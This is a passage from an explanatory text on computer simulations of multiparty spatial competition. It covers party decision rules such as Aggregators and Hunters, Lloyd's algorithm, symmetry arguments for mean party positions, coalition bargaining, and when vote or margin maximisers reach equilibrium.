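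Three Aggregators settle at −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The boundaries between them are at −0.61 and +0.61, and the average voter beyond +0.61 is at +1.22. The central party wins 46% of the vote and the others 27% each. The same calculation gives the resting points for larger numbers of parties:

| Number of Aggregators | Resting positions | Average distance from the centre | Average squared distance from a voter to the nearest party |
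|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | ±0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0, ±1.22 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 4 | ±0.45, ±1.51 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0, ±0.76, ±1.72 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Adding parties increases the spread, although their vote-weighted average position stays at zero. With an odd number of parties, one is in the centre, but only because policy lies on a single line. With two issues and normally distributed voters, three Aggregators can settle at the corners of a triangle, each about 1.04 from the centre.

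Two Aggregators could in principle remain at the median. If both stood at exactly zero and voters chose between them at random, the positions of each party's supporters would average zero and neither party would move. But even a slight separation would make them leave the median. From −0.01 and +0.01, they would next move to −0.80 and +0.80.

### Lloyd's algorithm

Engineers and statisticians know this procedure as Lloyd's algorithm. Stuart Lloyd devised it at Bell Labs in 1957 to represent a continuous signal with a small number of fixed values. The algorithm assigns every possible signal to the nearest fixed value, moves each value to the average of the signals assigned to it, then repeats both steps. If the signals are voters and the fixed values are parties, this is a simulation in which every party is an Aggregator.

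The procedure works because neither step can increase the average squared distance between voters and their parties. A voter who switches to a nearer party reduces her own distance, and a party that moves to its supporters' average position minimizes its total squared distance from them. The steps repeat until neither can reduce the average further. For normally distributed voters on one line, the positions in the table are the best possible. In other electorates, or with more issues, Aggregators may stop at an arrangement that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

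Laver and Ernest Sergenti measure how badly a party system represents voters by the average squared distance from voters to their nearest party, which they call "voter misery". In the two-party example, misery is 1 when both parties stand at the median and 0.36 when they stand at ±0.80. Two parties at the median represent voters no better than a single party there would. About 69% of voters, those more than 0.4 from the centre, are closer to a party under the Aggregators' arrangement, while the other 31% would be better off if both parties converged.

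But ±0.80 is not an equilibrium for parties that want votes. If the right-hand party moved to zero, its share would rise from 50% to about 66%. Having lost its more central supporters, the remaining Aggregator would move to the average position of the rest, −1.07, and lose still more votes. If its rival stayed at zero, the Aggregator would end up at −1.22 with 27% of the vote. Geyer and Mellacher make the general point that an Aggregator that loses voters on its right moves left.

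### Hunters, and parties that come and go

Laver and Sergenti developed the model further in their book *Party Competition* (2012), which treats politics as a system that is neither random nor in equilibrium. Their voters have opinions on two issues and support the nearest party. Eguíluz explains in a review, also titled *Party Competition*, that they began with contests in which every party follows the same rule, then mixed the rules and let parties appear and disappear.

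When opinion was distributed symmetrically, voters were best represented if all the parties were Aggregators, as one would expect from Lloyd's algorithm. Eguíluz reports that in asymmetric electorates, representation improved as the number of Hunters increased.

A Hunter keeps moving even after it finds a good position, so its distance from the centre is an average over many rounds, not a resting point like those in the table. Lehrer and Schumacher report Laver and Sergenti's explanation of how the number of parties affects this distance: as more compete, the centre becomes overcrowded, and parties that respond to votes have a reason to leave it. In a normal electorate the centre has the most voters, but a party that shares them with three or four neighbours may do better farther out.

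Hunters still tend to be closer to the centre than is best for representation. This may explain why, in Schilperoord and Laver (2007), *Spatial models of political competition with endogenous political parties*, the adaptive rule that won the most votes left citizens less happy, on average, than other rules did. Another party near the centre adds little for voters there, while voters far from the centre may have no party nearby.

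New parties are another source of spread in Laver and Sergenti's model. In Laver's code, a party disappears if a running average of its vote share falls below a threshold, as long as more than two parties remain. A new party is most likely to appear where there are many voters and the nearest party is far away, because the program multiplies the share of voters at each position by their squared distance from that party. If every existing party stood at the centre of a normally distributed electorate, a new one would be most likely to appear about 1.4 standard deviations away. Parties that converge therefore make a new rival more likely to appear away from the centre, even if no existing party would choose to move there.

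The later code *Party competition Ch8* adds settings for how fast parties move, how satisfied they must be before they stop, and how far they search. Eguíluz notes that the success of the vote-seeking rules depended critically on such settings, so generalizing about Hunters from one version of the rule is risky.

Laver and Sergenti also compared the model with European party systems between 1989 and 2002. They used all the available data to find settings that could reproduce what had happened, and then inferred, for example, to what extent a given party had been seeking votes. Eguíluz says that one would expect such a test to predict the last election from the earlier ones. This shows that the model can resemble real party systems if a modeller chooses suitable settings, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

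### Adding coalition governments

When no party wins a majority, the parties must bargain over who governs, but Laver and Sergenti's model stops at the election. Lehrer and Schumacher added the bargaining stage. The parties in their model value office, policy or a mixture of the two, and do not know what the other parties want.

After each election, the parties rank every possible government and report their rankings to a neutral head of state. The head of state combines the rankings, giving more weight to larger parties, and proposes the government that ranks highest overall. Each party supports the proposal if it is at least as good for them as keeping the present government as a caretaker. A proposal succeeds if every party in the proposed government and a majority of parliament support it. Otherwise the head of state proposes the next government on the list, and the caretaker stays if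 every proposal fails. A government's policy is the average of its member parties' positions, weighted by their seats.

Lehrer and Schumacher also introduced two rules that respond to governments instead of voters. A "Governator" moves towards the position of the outgoing government. A "Satisficing Governator" does the same in opposition but keeps its position while in office.

When all the parties in a simulation followed the same rule, Hunters and Aggregators stood farther from the centre as the number of parties grew, while both kinds of Governator stood closer to it. The simulation's settings, including the number and characteristics of the parties, explained over 99% of the variation in the Aggregators' average distance from the centre, but only about 81% of the variation in the Hunters'. The result of an all-Aggregator run should therefore be easy to predict, which makes it a good way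 to check a program. An all-Hunter run needs more repetition before an unusual distance can be considered meaningful.

Governators converged, but they did not represent voters well. Once a government had lasted several rounds, all the parties gathered at its position, which could be well away from the centre and depended mainly on where the parties had started. With eight parties, government policy represented voters about three times as badly under Governators as under Stickers, by Lehrer and Schumacher's measure.

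Aggregators represented voters best in government as well as in parliament, apart from some extreme cases. In the three-party example, a government of the central Aggregator and the one at +1.22 would have a weighted average position of about +0.45, while a government of all three parties, or of the two outer ones, would be at zero. Government policy can therefore be much closer to the median than most of the parties' platforms, so a simulation that includes coalitions should report the government's position separately from the parties'.

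Lehrer and Schumacher then let parties pick a new rule at random whenever their results were disappointing. Each of the five rules typically accounted for about a fifth of the parties, which does not support the idea that competition would eliminate every rule except vote-seeking. But these parties judged their success by office and policy, and the result might have been different if they had judged it by votes alone.

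### When voters change their minds

All these simulations keep voters' opinions fixed. Geyer and Mellacher let voters influence one another and let parties influence their supporters. In each round, a voter's new position on an issue is

(1 − α − β) × her old position + α × the average position of like-minded voters + β × her party's position.

α sets the strength of social influence, and β sets the strength of "party attraction". The confidence bound determines how similar two voters must be to influence each other. At its highest value, any two voters can influence each other.

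The study drew the positions of 1,000 voters from a uniform distribution, instead of a normal one, on a square with sides of length 1. It tried 620 combinations of parties, with up to four parties following each of Laver's rules, and ran each setting 100 times for 500 rounds. Reusing the starting positions made it possible to compare the same electorate with and without changing opinions.

When opinions were fixed, the simulations reproduced Laver's results. Hunters were highly successful, Aggregators did almost as well, and Stickers and Predators did much worse.

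Social influence with a wide confidence bound brought the parties closer to the centre. Voters moved towards the average of everyone's original opinions and formed a consensus there. Aggregators followed their supporters and Predators followed the largest party, so both ended up at the consensus. Stickers could not follow, and Hunters often failed to find the voters, since a small move gives a Hunter no information when there are no voters nearby. The parties' average distance from the centre fell sharply, and it fell even more when Geyer and Mellacher weighted each party by its votes, because hardly anyone voted for the parties left behind.

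This outcome resembles the median voter result, but the parties converged because the voters had converged first, not because they were competing for the median voter. When the starting electorate is evenly spread, the mean and the median are also nearly the same. A modeller who recorded only the parties' final positions could easily mistake this for convergence through competition.

A confidence bound of 0.15 instead produced several separate clusters of voters and made the electorate more polarised. Party attraction also worked against convergence, because it pulled voters towards the parties they already supported, so a party away from the centre could gather a loyal group. Compared with fixed opinions, party attraction alone scattered the parties more widely and made both parties and voters more polarised. It also reduced voter misery. Voters who adopt their party's views end up close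 to it, so low misery in such a run does not show that the parties have adapted to the voters.

The parties' average distance from the centre also depended on the mix of rules they followed. Across all scenarios, it rose with the share of Stickers and Hunters and fell with the share of Predators. The share of Aggregators had no clear effect. Aggregators spread out, but they were not noticeably farther from the centre than the mix of other parties they replaced.

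When voters' opinions can move, a small change in a simulation's settings may produce a different kind of outcome. *A modified Hegselmann-Krause model for interacting voters and political parties* (2024) includes simulations with three parties that start at 0.2, 0.53 and 0.86 on a single line. In one case, the highest party kept a base of loyal voters while competing with the middle party for a cluster of swing voters, which eventually dissolved. In another, voters formed a single cluster around the lowest party. Both cases show that a party far from the original centre can become central by attracting voters to itself, though neither is a prediction about three-party systems in general.

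### Whether these rules test the theorem

People who expect convergence reply that the Hotelling-Downs argument is about parties that seek votes, so rules that do not seek votes cannot test it. If two Aggregators stop at ±0.80, each could have won more votes by moving toward the center, and nobody should be surprised that they did not meet.

The reply is plainly right about Stickers, whose distance from the centre depends on where the program puts them. Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Effect of Electoral Seat Bias on Political Polarization*, simulate elections with twelve parties that never move, to study how electoral systems affect voters. They find that systems favouring large parties make voters more polarised, but because the parties are fixed, the simulations cannot show where parties would move. The program scatters them over a disc of radius 2, which puts them about 1.33 from the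 centre on average. Boratyn and Stolicki left out party movement partly because early work suggested that the results would depend heavily on the balance between the strategic incentive to move inward and the pressure to express distinctive views. They had little data for setting that balance.

The reply is also right about Aggregators when two parties compete. An Aggregator facing a rival at zero retreats to −1.22 and loses by 46 points. With more parties, though, an Aggregator may lose very little by ignoring votes. Aggregators did almost as well as Hunters in Geyer and Mellacher's simulations with fixed opinions, so a party that wanted votes might have no strong reason to abandon the Aggregator rule. For *A tournament of party decision rules*, Fowler and Laver (2008) asked researchers to submit rules and ran them against one another. The most successful rule aimed for a good enough short-run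 result instead of the maximum. These results weaken the assumption that parties which want votes must behave like vote maximisers, but they come from contests with two issues and many competing rules, not from the two-party case that the convergence argument covers.

Predators are harder to classify. They aim to be the largest party, but they copy the leader without checking whether the move will gain votes. Two Predators that start at −0.5 and +1, and move up to 0.2 at a time, will keep overtaking each other until both stand at the median, zero. If they start at +0.3 and +1, the party at +1 joins its rival at +0.3 and both stay there. Predators therefore tend to converge on each other, but they reach the median only if their starting positions lead them past it. Geyer and Mellacher point out that when there are more parties, a Predator that reaches a popular position also has to share the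 voters there with the party that already holds it. *Replicating Electoral Success* proves that imitating candidates converge on the centre when each election has two, three or four candidates. With five or more, they do not converge.

The reply does not affect Hunters, since they respond only to votes. If several Hunters stay away from the centre, the modeller needs another explanation, and the obvious one is the number of parties. But Hunters seek votes crudely, and two of them on a single line can get stuck. If both step inward by the same amount at the same time, the midpoint between them does not change and neither gains votes. Both then turn round and step outward, again gain nothing, and turn back. Two Hunters at −1 and +1 could repeat this forever. The modeller can avoid the problem by having them move one at a time and compare their votes just before and after each move. Adding a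 second issue also avoids it, because the Hunters then turn in random directions.

The Explorer, from Laver and Sergenti's later set of rules, is a better candidate for testing the theorem. It looks for positions near its own that would win more votes, and Geyer and Mellacher think it may be the closest of the rules to the kind of party Downs had in mind. Another option is to vary how much a party cares about votes. The simulation program *Opinion dynamics* has a setting for this. At its highest value, parties care only about their vote share, and lowering it draws them towards the average position of their supporters. A modeller could use it to measure how far apart two vote-seeking parties move as they start to take their supporters' views into account.

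## The view that only the average should be at the centre

On this view, the benchmark applies only to the mean party position, and how far each party stands from the centre depends on the rules it follows. Two parties that meet at the median have an average position of zero, and so do two Aggregators that settle at ±0.80. A modeller can therefore often predict the average without knowing whether parties should converge or spread out. The prediction holds for any number of parties, but only if the simulation treats left and right alike, and it usually applies to the average over many runs.

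### Four positions that can be at the centre

The statement that "the parties were at the centre" could have four meanings. Suppose three parties stand at −0.6, −0.4 and +1.0 in the standard normal electorate, where they win 31%, 31% and 38% of the vote.

- **Every party** is at the centre only if all three stand at or near zero. Here the closest is 0.4 away.
- **The unweighted mean** counts each party equally. It is (−0.6 − 0.4 + 1.0)/3, which is exactly zero.
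- **The vote-weighted mean** multiplies each position by the party's share of the vote. It is +0.07, because the party on the right has more votes than either of the others.
- **The winner's or government's position** depends on who takes office. If the largest party governs alone, it is +1.0. If the other two form a coalition and seats match votes, their weighted average is −0.50.

If all parties converge on zero, the other three quantities are also zero, but the reverse does not hold. In one of Campbell and Ackland's simulations, the mean is at the centre but no likely government is. Voters have moderate opinions on each of two issues taken separately, but the opinions are correlated, so the electorate has two peaks at opposite ends of a diagonal. Four parties move to the peaks, two to each, so a coalition of the two parties at either peak has policies away from the middle on both issues.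 Campbell and Ackland conclude that a multiparty system gives more voters a party that represents them, but a less representative government.

### The symmetry argument

The expected mean position is zero if three conditions hold. First, the electorate is symmetric about zero, with as many voters at +0.7 as at −0.7, for example. Second, any set of starting positions is as likely as the same set with the signs reversed. Third, the rules treat left and right alike, so reversing every party's position reverses its possible moves without changing their probabilities.

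The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any run and list the parties' positions in every round. Reverse all the signs to get the mirrored run.
2. The two sets of starting positions are equally likely.
3. Each party in the mirrored run faces mirrored rivals and the same electorate, so it wins the same share of the vote. The rules make its mirrored move as likely as the original one.
4. The same holds in every later round, so the two complete histories are equally likely.
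5. If the mean position in some round is m in one history, it is −m in the other. The two cancel, and every history has such a partner, so the expected mean is zero.

If M is the mean position in a given round, then M and −M have the same probability distribution. Therefore E(M) = −E(M), so E(M) = 0.

The argument does not depend on the number of parties, their motives or whether their positions ever settle, so the result holds in the first round as well as the thousandth. It also applies to any other quantity that changes sign when left and right are swapped, including the vote-weighted mean, the winner's position and the position of any one named party. It does not apply to the spread of positions, because a party at −0.8 is as far from the centre as a party at +0.8.

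A random sample of voters is rarely perfectly symmetrical, but the argument still holds if each run draws a new sample, because a lopsided sample is as likely as its mirror image. If the modeller uses the same sample for every run, its small imbalance stays in the results however many runs there are.

### What breaks the symmetry

Each of these can move the expected mean away from zero:

- **A skewed electorate**, which has a longer tail on one side.
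- **Lopsided starts**, such as random positions between −1 and +2.
- **A non-policy advantage for one side.** Modeling Commons' *Party competition Ch9*, the code for another chapter of Laver and Sergenti's book, gives party leaders different levels of "valence", meaning appeal that has nothing to do with policy. This does no harm if the program hands out valence without regard to position, but it does if the popular leaders are always on the left.
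- **Uneven turnout**, where voters on one side stay at home more often.
- **One-sided entry.** Entry near dissatisfied voters can be symmetrical, and so can the random locations that *Party competition Ch8* offers as an alternative. Adding a new party at +1.5 in every run is not.
- **Biased tie-breaking.** If a program lists the parties from left to right and gives every undecided voter to the first on the list, the left gains. Campbell and Ackland keep the parties off the points of their voter grid, which avoids ambiguity when two parties are in the same place.
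- **Uneven boundaries**, such as limits on party positions at −2 and +3.

A simulation's starting conditions can also look symmetrical when they aren't. Suppose party A always starts at −1, party B always starts at +1, and A always moves first. If both seek votes and the available positions are 0.1 apart, A jumps to +0.9, B replies at +0.8, and they keep overtaking each other until they reach zero. Both parties are right of the centre in every round until the last few moves. This happens in every run, so the mirror image, in which B jumps to the left first, never occurs. Tossing a coin to decide who moves first restores the symmetry.

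Skew can have a large effect. In the exponential electorate, where the median voter is at 0.69 and the mean voter at 1, two Aggregators settle at 0.59 and 2.59. Their unweighted mean is 1.59, well to the right of both the median and the mean voter. The party at 2.59 has only 20% of the vote but counts for half of the unweighted mean.

### Many runs and one long run

The expected mean is an average over all the runs a program could produce, and a single run can be far from it. For example, if the program draws the positions of four Stickers, which never move, from a standard normal distribution, their mean is zero on average but has a standard deviation of 1/√4, or 0.5. In about a third of runs, the mean will be more than 0.5 from the centre. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. Making one run longer doesn't reduce it, because the parties stay where they started.

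Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations*, compare the information in one run to what a single draw, such as 2.57, reveals about its probability distribution. They also explain that a single long run is enough when the program can eventually get from any state to any other. A state includes the parties' positions and anything else the rules use, such as the direction of a Hunter's last move. The share of time the program spends in each state over a very long run then does not depend on where it began. In a symmetrical simulation of this kind, the mean position averaged over time will approach zero.

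Stickers fail this test, and Aggregators can fail it too. Suppose half the voters form a narrow bell curve around −2 and the other half form one around +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three Aggregators may settle at −2, 1.6 and 2.4, with one party serving the left-hand group and two sharing the right-hand group. Their mean then stays at +0.67. The mirrored outcome, with a mean of −0.67, is equally likely, so the average over many runs is still zero even though none of these runs has a mean near zero. Campbell and Ackland's five vote-seeking parties also divided unevenly in a two-peaked electorate, with two going to one peak and three to the other.

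Adding a little randomness to the rules can free parties from positions like these. Izquierdo and colleagues show that even tiny amounts can make the long-run result independent of the start, though the run may have to be extremely long. Campbell and Ackland's parties sometimes accept a loss of votes, so they can in principle reach any position. But when abstention was common and activists were influential, four parties stayed in the four corners of the policy square for about 7,000 steps before any of them switched. Two or three parties could also end up in corners. With three, the mean is a third of the way from the centre to the corner opposite the empty one, and a run of a few thousand steps might record only that mean.

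There is no general rule for how long a run should be. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest starting several runs from very different positions and comparing the results, since a disagreement shows that the runs were too short. Campbell and Ackland checked their measure of spread this way and found that it was the same from different starts, although the parties' final positions differed.

Successive rounds of one run are also much less informative than the same number of separate runs. Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models*, point out that values at the same date are independent across runs but not within a run. If the mean positions in consecutive rounds have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation shrinks by 1% with each additional round between them, then 10,000 rounds provide only about as much information as 50 independent observations.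 A modeller who relies on a long run must also discard the early rounds, which still reflect the starting positions. An average over many symmetrical runs needs no warm-up period, because its expected value is zero from the beginning.

### An average that is exact

When each party stands at the average position of its supporters, the vote-weighted mean of party positions is predictable in every run, even if the electorate is asymmetrical.

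Suppose there are N voters, all of whom vote. Party j has nⱼ supporters and stands at their average position, pⱼ. The sum of its supporters' positions is therefore nⱼpⱼ. Its share of the vote is nⱼ/N, so the vote-weighted mean is

Σ (nⱼ/N) pⱼ = (1/N) Σ nⱼpⱼ.

Since every voter supports exactly one party, summing nⱼpⱼ over the parties gives the sum of all voters' positions. Dividing by N gives the electorate's mean.

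The proof holds for any number of parties or issues, even if voters choose at random rather than choosing the nearest party. In the skewed electorate, for example, the vote-weighted mean of the two Aggregators' positions is 80% of 0.59 plus 20% of 2.59, which is 1, the position of the mean voter. The median voter is at 0.69, so this average is at the centre only if "the centre" means the mean. If some people abstain, the vote-weighted mean equals the mean of those who voted.

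The mean must be weighted by the votes that the parties used to choose their positions. When the two Aggregators in the normal electorate made their first move, to −0.65 and +0.96, they were responding to votes of 59.9% and 40.1%. Weighted by those votes, the mean of their new positions is zero. At the next election they win 56.3% and 43.7%, and weighting the same positions by the new votes gives +0.06. A modeller who finds a small discrepancy like this may have recorded the votes one step late. The discrepancy disappears once the parties settle.

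*Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) notes that the same identity holds for any arrangement of fixed values at which Lloyd's algorithm comes to rest. It also states that, on a single line, only one such arrangement exists for each number of values if the logarithm of the density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. The normal distribution meets this condition. If Aggregators in a normal electorate settled in a lopsided arrangement, its mirror image would be a second arrangement, which this result rules out. Their unweighted mean must therefore also be zero in every run once they settle in distinct positions. The electorate with two separate groups does not meet the condition, which is why three Aggregators could settle there with a mean of +0.67.

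### When policy matches the median on average

The winner's position matters more to voters than the average of the platforms. Its expected value is zero when the parties are symmetric, but real parties rarely are. Cukierman and Spiegel (2003) examine the asymmetric case in *When Is the Median Voter Paradigm a Reasonable Guide for Policy Choices*. Many economists who study taxation or public debt leave out parties and assume that the government does what the median voter wants. Cukierman and Spiegel compare that policy with the average policy under two competing parties.

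The party leaders in the model want office, but a leader who wins gets less support from her party the farther her platform is from the policy its core supporters prefer. Both leaders choose their platforms before they know exactly where the median voter is, and the winner carries out her platform. If both want office enough, they choose the centre, and otherwise they choose platforms on opposite sides of it.

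Let the left party's platform be a distance d₁ to the left of the centre and the right party's a distance d₂ to the right, and let P be the left party's chance of winning. The expected policy is

−P·d₁ + (1 − P)·d₂,

which is zero when P = d₂/(d₁ + d₂). Equal distances and equal chances satisfy this. If the distances are unequal, the party closer to the centre is the favourite, and this has two opposing effects. Its moderate platform draws the expected policy towards the centre, but the party also gets to carry out that platform more often, which draws the policy towards its own side.

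Suppose the platforms are at −0.5 and +1, so that the left party wins whenever the median voter is below 0.25. For the expected policy to be zero, it has to win two elections in three. Whether it does depends on how uncertain the median voter's position is. If that position follows a normal distribution centred at zero, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the median voter's position | Left party's chance of winning | Expected policy |
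|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | −0.26 |
| 0.58 | 67% | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 60% | +0.10 |

The unweighted mean of the platforms is +0.25 in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to policy here. The table keeps the platforms fixed to show the two effects, but the leaders in Cukierman and Spiegel's model would choose new platforms as the uncertainty changed. Their general result has the same pattern if the median voter is more likely to be near the centre than far from it and neither party has a big advantage. Policy then leans towards the favourite when the platforms are far apart and towards the underdog when they are close together. With a very strong favourite, policy always leans towards the underdog. Skewed uncertainty about the median voter adds another bias.

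Even when uncertainty is symmetrical, average policy matches the median only under a set of conditions that Cukierman and Spiegel describe as "rather narrow". But the bias away from the median is small under a considerably wider range of conditions, so average policy may be close to the median without matching it exactly.

Some evidence suggests that actual governments behave this way. McDonald, Mendes and Budge, in *What Are Elections For?*, studied 471 governments in 20 democracies from around 1950 to 1995. They scored each party by subtracting the percentage of left-wing statements in its manifesto from the percentage of right-wing ones, and took a government's position to be the average of its parties, weighted by seats. The typical government was 14.8 points from the median voter in countries with single-member districts and 7.6 points away under proportional representation. They consider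 ten points roughly the difference between a liberal party and a conservative one.

When McDonald and colleagues let errors to the left and right cancel over time, the gaps fell to 5.6 and 1.5 points. Alternating governments of the left and right can therefore average close to the median over several decades, although the parties did not converge and most governments are some way from the median while in office.

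Warwick (2010), in *Bilateralism or the median mandate?*, objects that little can be inferred about any particular government from a match on average, as McDonald and Budge acknowledged in later work. Warwick also notes that McDonald and colleagues estimated the median voter's position from party positions and vote shares, a method that is sure to be right only if voters choose the nearest party, each party stands at its supporters' average position, and the median party's voters are evenly spread. Among 154 governments for which surveys were also available, government positions had a correlation of 0.51 with these estimated medians but only 0.05 with medians taken from the surveys.

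The problem may lie in the surveys, since people might place themselves on the left or right by the standards of their own country. *Representation as a median mandate*, a reply to Warwick, doubts that the alternative theory adds much but accepts that time horizons deserve serious consideration. It is not obvious that voters would accept a government that is ten points too far left for four years just because the next one will be ten points too far right.

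### Whether such an easy prediction is worth checking

Almost any symmetrical program will have an expected mean party position of zero, the centre. This is true even if the parties are Stickers, which never respond to voters, or if they move at random or away from the centre. A mean at the centre is therefore no evidence that the parties were competing for votes, let alone that the median voter theorem explains their behaviour, so the mean cannot be used to test a theory of competition.

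The prediction that the average party position will be at the centre is still useful for checking the program, because it depends on so few assumptions. If vote-seeking parties do not converge, the cause might be the number of parties, the search rule or the length of the run. But if the mean position in a supposedly symmetrical program stays away from zero over enough runs, something in the program must be treating left and right differently.

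An error of this kind is easy to make. The range functions in many programming languages leave out the end value, so a modeller who asks for positions from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 may get a list that ends at 1.9. Four Stickers placed at random on that list have an expected mean of −0.05. Nobody would notice this bias in a single run, because the mean has a standard deviation of 0.58. The bias would reach twice the standard error only after about 530 runs.

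Too few runs can make a faulty program look sound. Pangallo and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-examined a simulation of an ancient farming population in Arizona. With 15 runs, the simulated average number of households over a period of about a century seemed consistent with the historical record, but only because the estimate was so imprecise. With 100 to 600 runs for each year of that period, the average clearly differed from the record.

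A modeller can avoid most of this work by comparing individual runs with their mirror images. Izquierdo and colleagues stress that a simulation is not truly random, because the same inputs and random seed (the number that starts the sequence of pseudorandom draws) always produce the same output. The modeller can therefore repeat a run with the signs of all voters' positions, parties' starting positions and random changes of direction reversed. In each round, every party should then be at minus its position in the original run, apart from tiny rounding errors. If a party is not, the modeller can start looking for the mistake in the first round where this happens. This check will miss an error that affects both sides equally, such as a step twice as long as intended.

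## How many parties compete and what they try to maximise

The proof of convergence works for two parties. When a third competes, the median is no longer a safe position, even if all the other assumptions hold. The parties' exact goal also starts to matter, because a party can then gain votes by moving and still fall further behind the leader.

### Three parties at the median

Suppose three parties stand at zero in the standard normal electorate and everyone votes. Voters have no reason to prefer any party, so each wins a third of the vote. If one party moves to +0.1, it wins everyone above 0.05, which is 48.0% of the electorate, and the other two get 26.0% each. *Many-Candidate Nash Equilibria for Elections Involving Random Selection* (Rosenthal, 2017) describes the general case, in which a candidate who moves slightly away from the other two wins nearly half the vote and they win just over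 a quarter each.

When there are only two parties, a party that moves away from the median loses, because the rival that stays there keeps a majority. With three parties, the two rivals that stay at the median split that majority, so the party that moves would win from any position less than about 0.86 from the centre.

The table shows what could happen next if parties can jump to any position in steps of 0.1. At each stage, a party with the fewest votes makes the move that gains it the most votes.

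| Move | A's position and share | B's position and share | C's position and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 (33.3%) | 0.0 (33.3%) | 0.0 (33.3%) |
| C moves | 0.0 (26.0%) | 0.0 (26.0%) | +0.1 (48.0%) |
| B moves | 0.0 (4.0%) | −0.1 (48.0%) | +0.1 (48.0%) |
| A moves | +0.2 (44.0%) | −0.1 (50.0%) | +0.1 (6.0%) |
| C moves | +0.2 (48.0%) | −0.1 (8.0%) | −0.2 (44.0%) |

Whichever of the three parties is in the middle loses voters to both neighbours and jumps to the outside, so the parties gradually spread out. Jumping stops gaining votes when the outer parties are about 0.65 from the centre on either side, because a party midway between them then wins about a quarter of the vote whether it stays or jumps. But either outer party could now win nearly half the vote by moving in beside the middle one, so the positions are still not stable.

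No other arrangement of three parties is an equilibrium either. A party that stands alone at the left or right end can always gain by moving inward, because it keeps the voters behind it and takes some from its neighbour. Mellacher (2025) explains in *Recovering the Original Downs Model of Spatial Party Competition* that each end position must therefore have two parties, and three parties are not enough to fill both ends. If all three share one position, any of them can move slightly to one side and win about half the vote or more. None of this depends on how voters are distributed.

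### Two vote maximisers per peak

A vote maximiser is a party that seeks the most votes or, equivalently when everyone votes, the largest share of ballots cast.

Eaton and Lipsey (1972) studied the equivalent problem for shops in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* and found that Hotelling's clustering at a single point occurs only with two firms. According to Mellacher, the version they published in 1975 also showed that the number of firms in equilibrium can be at most twice the number of peaks in the distribution of customers. The same limit applies to parties that maximise votes.

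Party positions can be stable only if there are at most two parties for each peak in the distribution of voters. When two parties share a position, they split its voters equally. Those voters must be evenly divided between the left and right of the position, or one party could move slightly towards the larger group and take all of it. A party that moves slightly left gains some voters at the left-hand edge of the pair's territory and loses some near the pair's position, so it benefits if voters are more concentrated at the edge. The pair is therefore stable only if voters are at least as concentrated at its position as at both edges, which normally means that there is a peak somewhere in its territory. A party that stands alone between two others also needs a peak in its territory. Three parties cannot share a position, because one of them could move slightly and take at least half the voters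 they share.

A normally distributed electorate has one peak, so no more than two vote-maximising parties can be in equilibrium. With any larger number, at least one party can always gain votes by moving. Electorates with more peaks can have more parties in equilibrium. Mellacher describes an electorate with three peaks, the middle one half as high as the others, where five vote maximisers can be in equilibrium, with two at each outer peak and one at the middle peak.

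A uniform electorate has no peak, so the limit does not apply to it in the same way. *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* states in its abstract that results for evenly spread customers do not generalise to any other distribution. This is a problem for modellers because many results for several parties assume a uniform electorate.

### Gaining votes and losing ground

A vote maximiser sometimes prefers losing to winning. *Candidate Positioning and Entry in a Political Competition* (Osborne, 1993) gives an example with four candidates and nine votes. A candidate loses with four votes if one rival gets the other five, and wins with three if each rival gets two. If she maximises votes, she prefers the first outcome because it gives her one more vote.

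A margin maximiser seeks the largest lead over its strongest rival, or the smallest deficit if it is behind. This aim is known in the literature as plurality maximisation. With two parties and full turnout, it is the same as maximising votes, but with four parties it can lead to a different outcome.

Mellacher's main example uses the standard normal electorate. Parties A and B stand at the first quartile, −0.67, and parties C and D at the third quartile, +0.67. Each wins 25%. If A moves to the median, the result is:

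| Party | Position | Share before A moves | Share after A moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.67, then 0 | 25% | 26.4% |
| B | −0.67 | 25% | 36.8% |
| C | +0.67 | 25% | 18.4% |
| D | +0.67 | 25% | 18.4% |

A gains 1.4 points, but B gains 11.8 because it no longer has to share the voters on the left. A was tied for first place and is now more than ten points behind. Smaller moves towards the centre would also leave A behind B. A step of 0.1, for example, would give A 25.4% and B 26.6%. A would lose votes if it stepped outwards or moved to the far side of C and D.

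The pairs at the quartiles are therefore an equilibrium for margin maximisers but not for vote maximisers. If the parties maximise votes, A moves to the median, which leaves C and D with 18.4% each. Either of them can then get about 25% by moving slightly further from the median than the other, whose share falls to about 12%. Two programs with the same voters and starting positions can produce a stable party system if the parties maximise margins, or constant movement if they maximise votes.

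Mellacher links the choice of goal to the electoral system. Under proportional representation, seats match votes, so a party that wants power should maximise its vote share. Under plurality rule, only first place counts, so gaining 1.4 points helps little if it causes another party to win the seat.

The equilibrium also needs the parties to be exactly at the quartiles, which a program with fixed steps may not allow. On a grid with steps of 0.1, pairs at ±0.7 are not stable, because a party that moves from −0.7 to −0.6 takes the lead with 26.2%. Pairs at ±0.6 are not stable either, because a party that moves from −0.6 to −0.7 takes the lead. But four margin maximisers can be stable at −0.7, −0.6, +0.6 and +0.7, with about 26% for each outer party and 24% for each inner one. This is as close to Mellacher's equilibrium as the grid permits.

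### When the quartiles are stable

Mellacher gives two conditions for this four-party equilibrium in an electorate with a single peak:

- **The two quartiles are equally far from the median.** The median voter is then halfway between the pairs, so each pair has half the electorate. Every symmetric electorate meets this condition. The exponential electorate does not, since its first quartile is 0.41 below the median and its third quartile is 0.69 above it.
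- **Voters are no more than twice as concentrated at the median as at the quartiles.** A party that steps inward from a pair gains voters near the median and gives up voters near the quartile to its former partner. Its net gain exceeds the partner's only if the density at the median is more than twice the density at the quartile.

In the normal electorate, the density at the median is only 1.26 times the density at the quartiles. A symmetric electorate with a sharper peak can fail the test. Suppose half the voters follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 1.4, both centred at zero. The overall standard deviation is still one, but the density at the median is about 2.2 times the density at the quartiles, so a margin maximiser would leave its partner and move inward.

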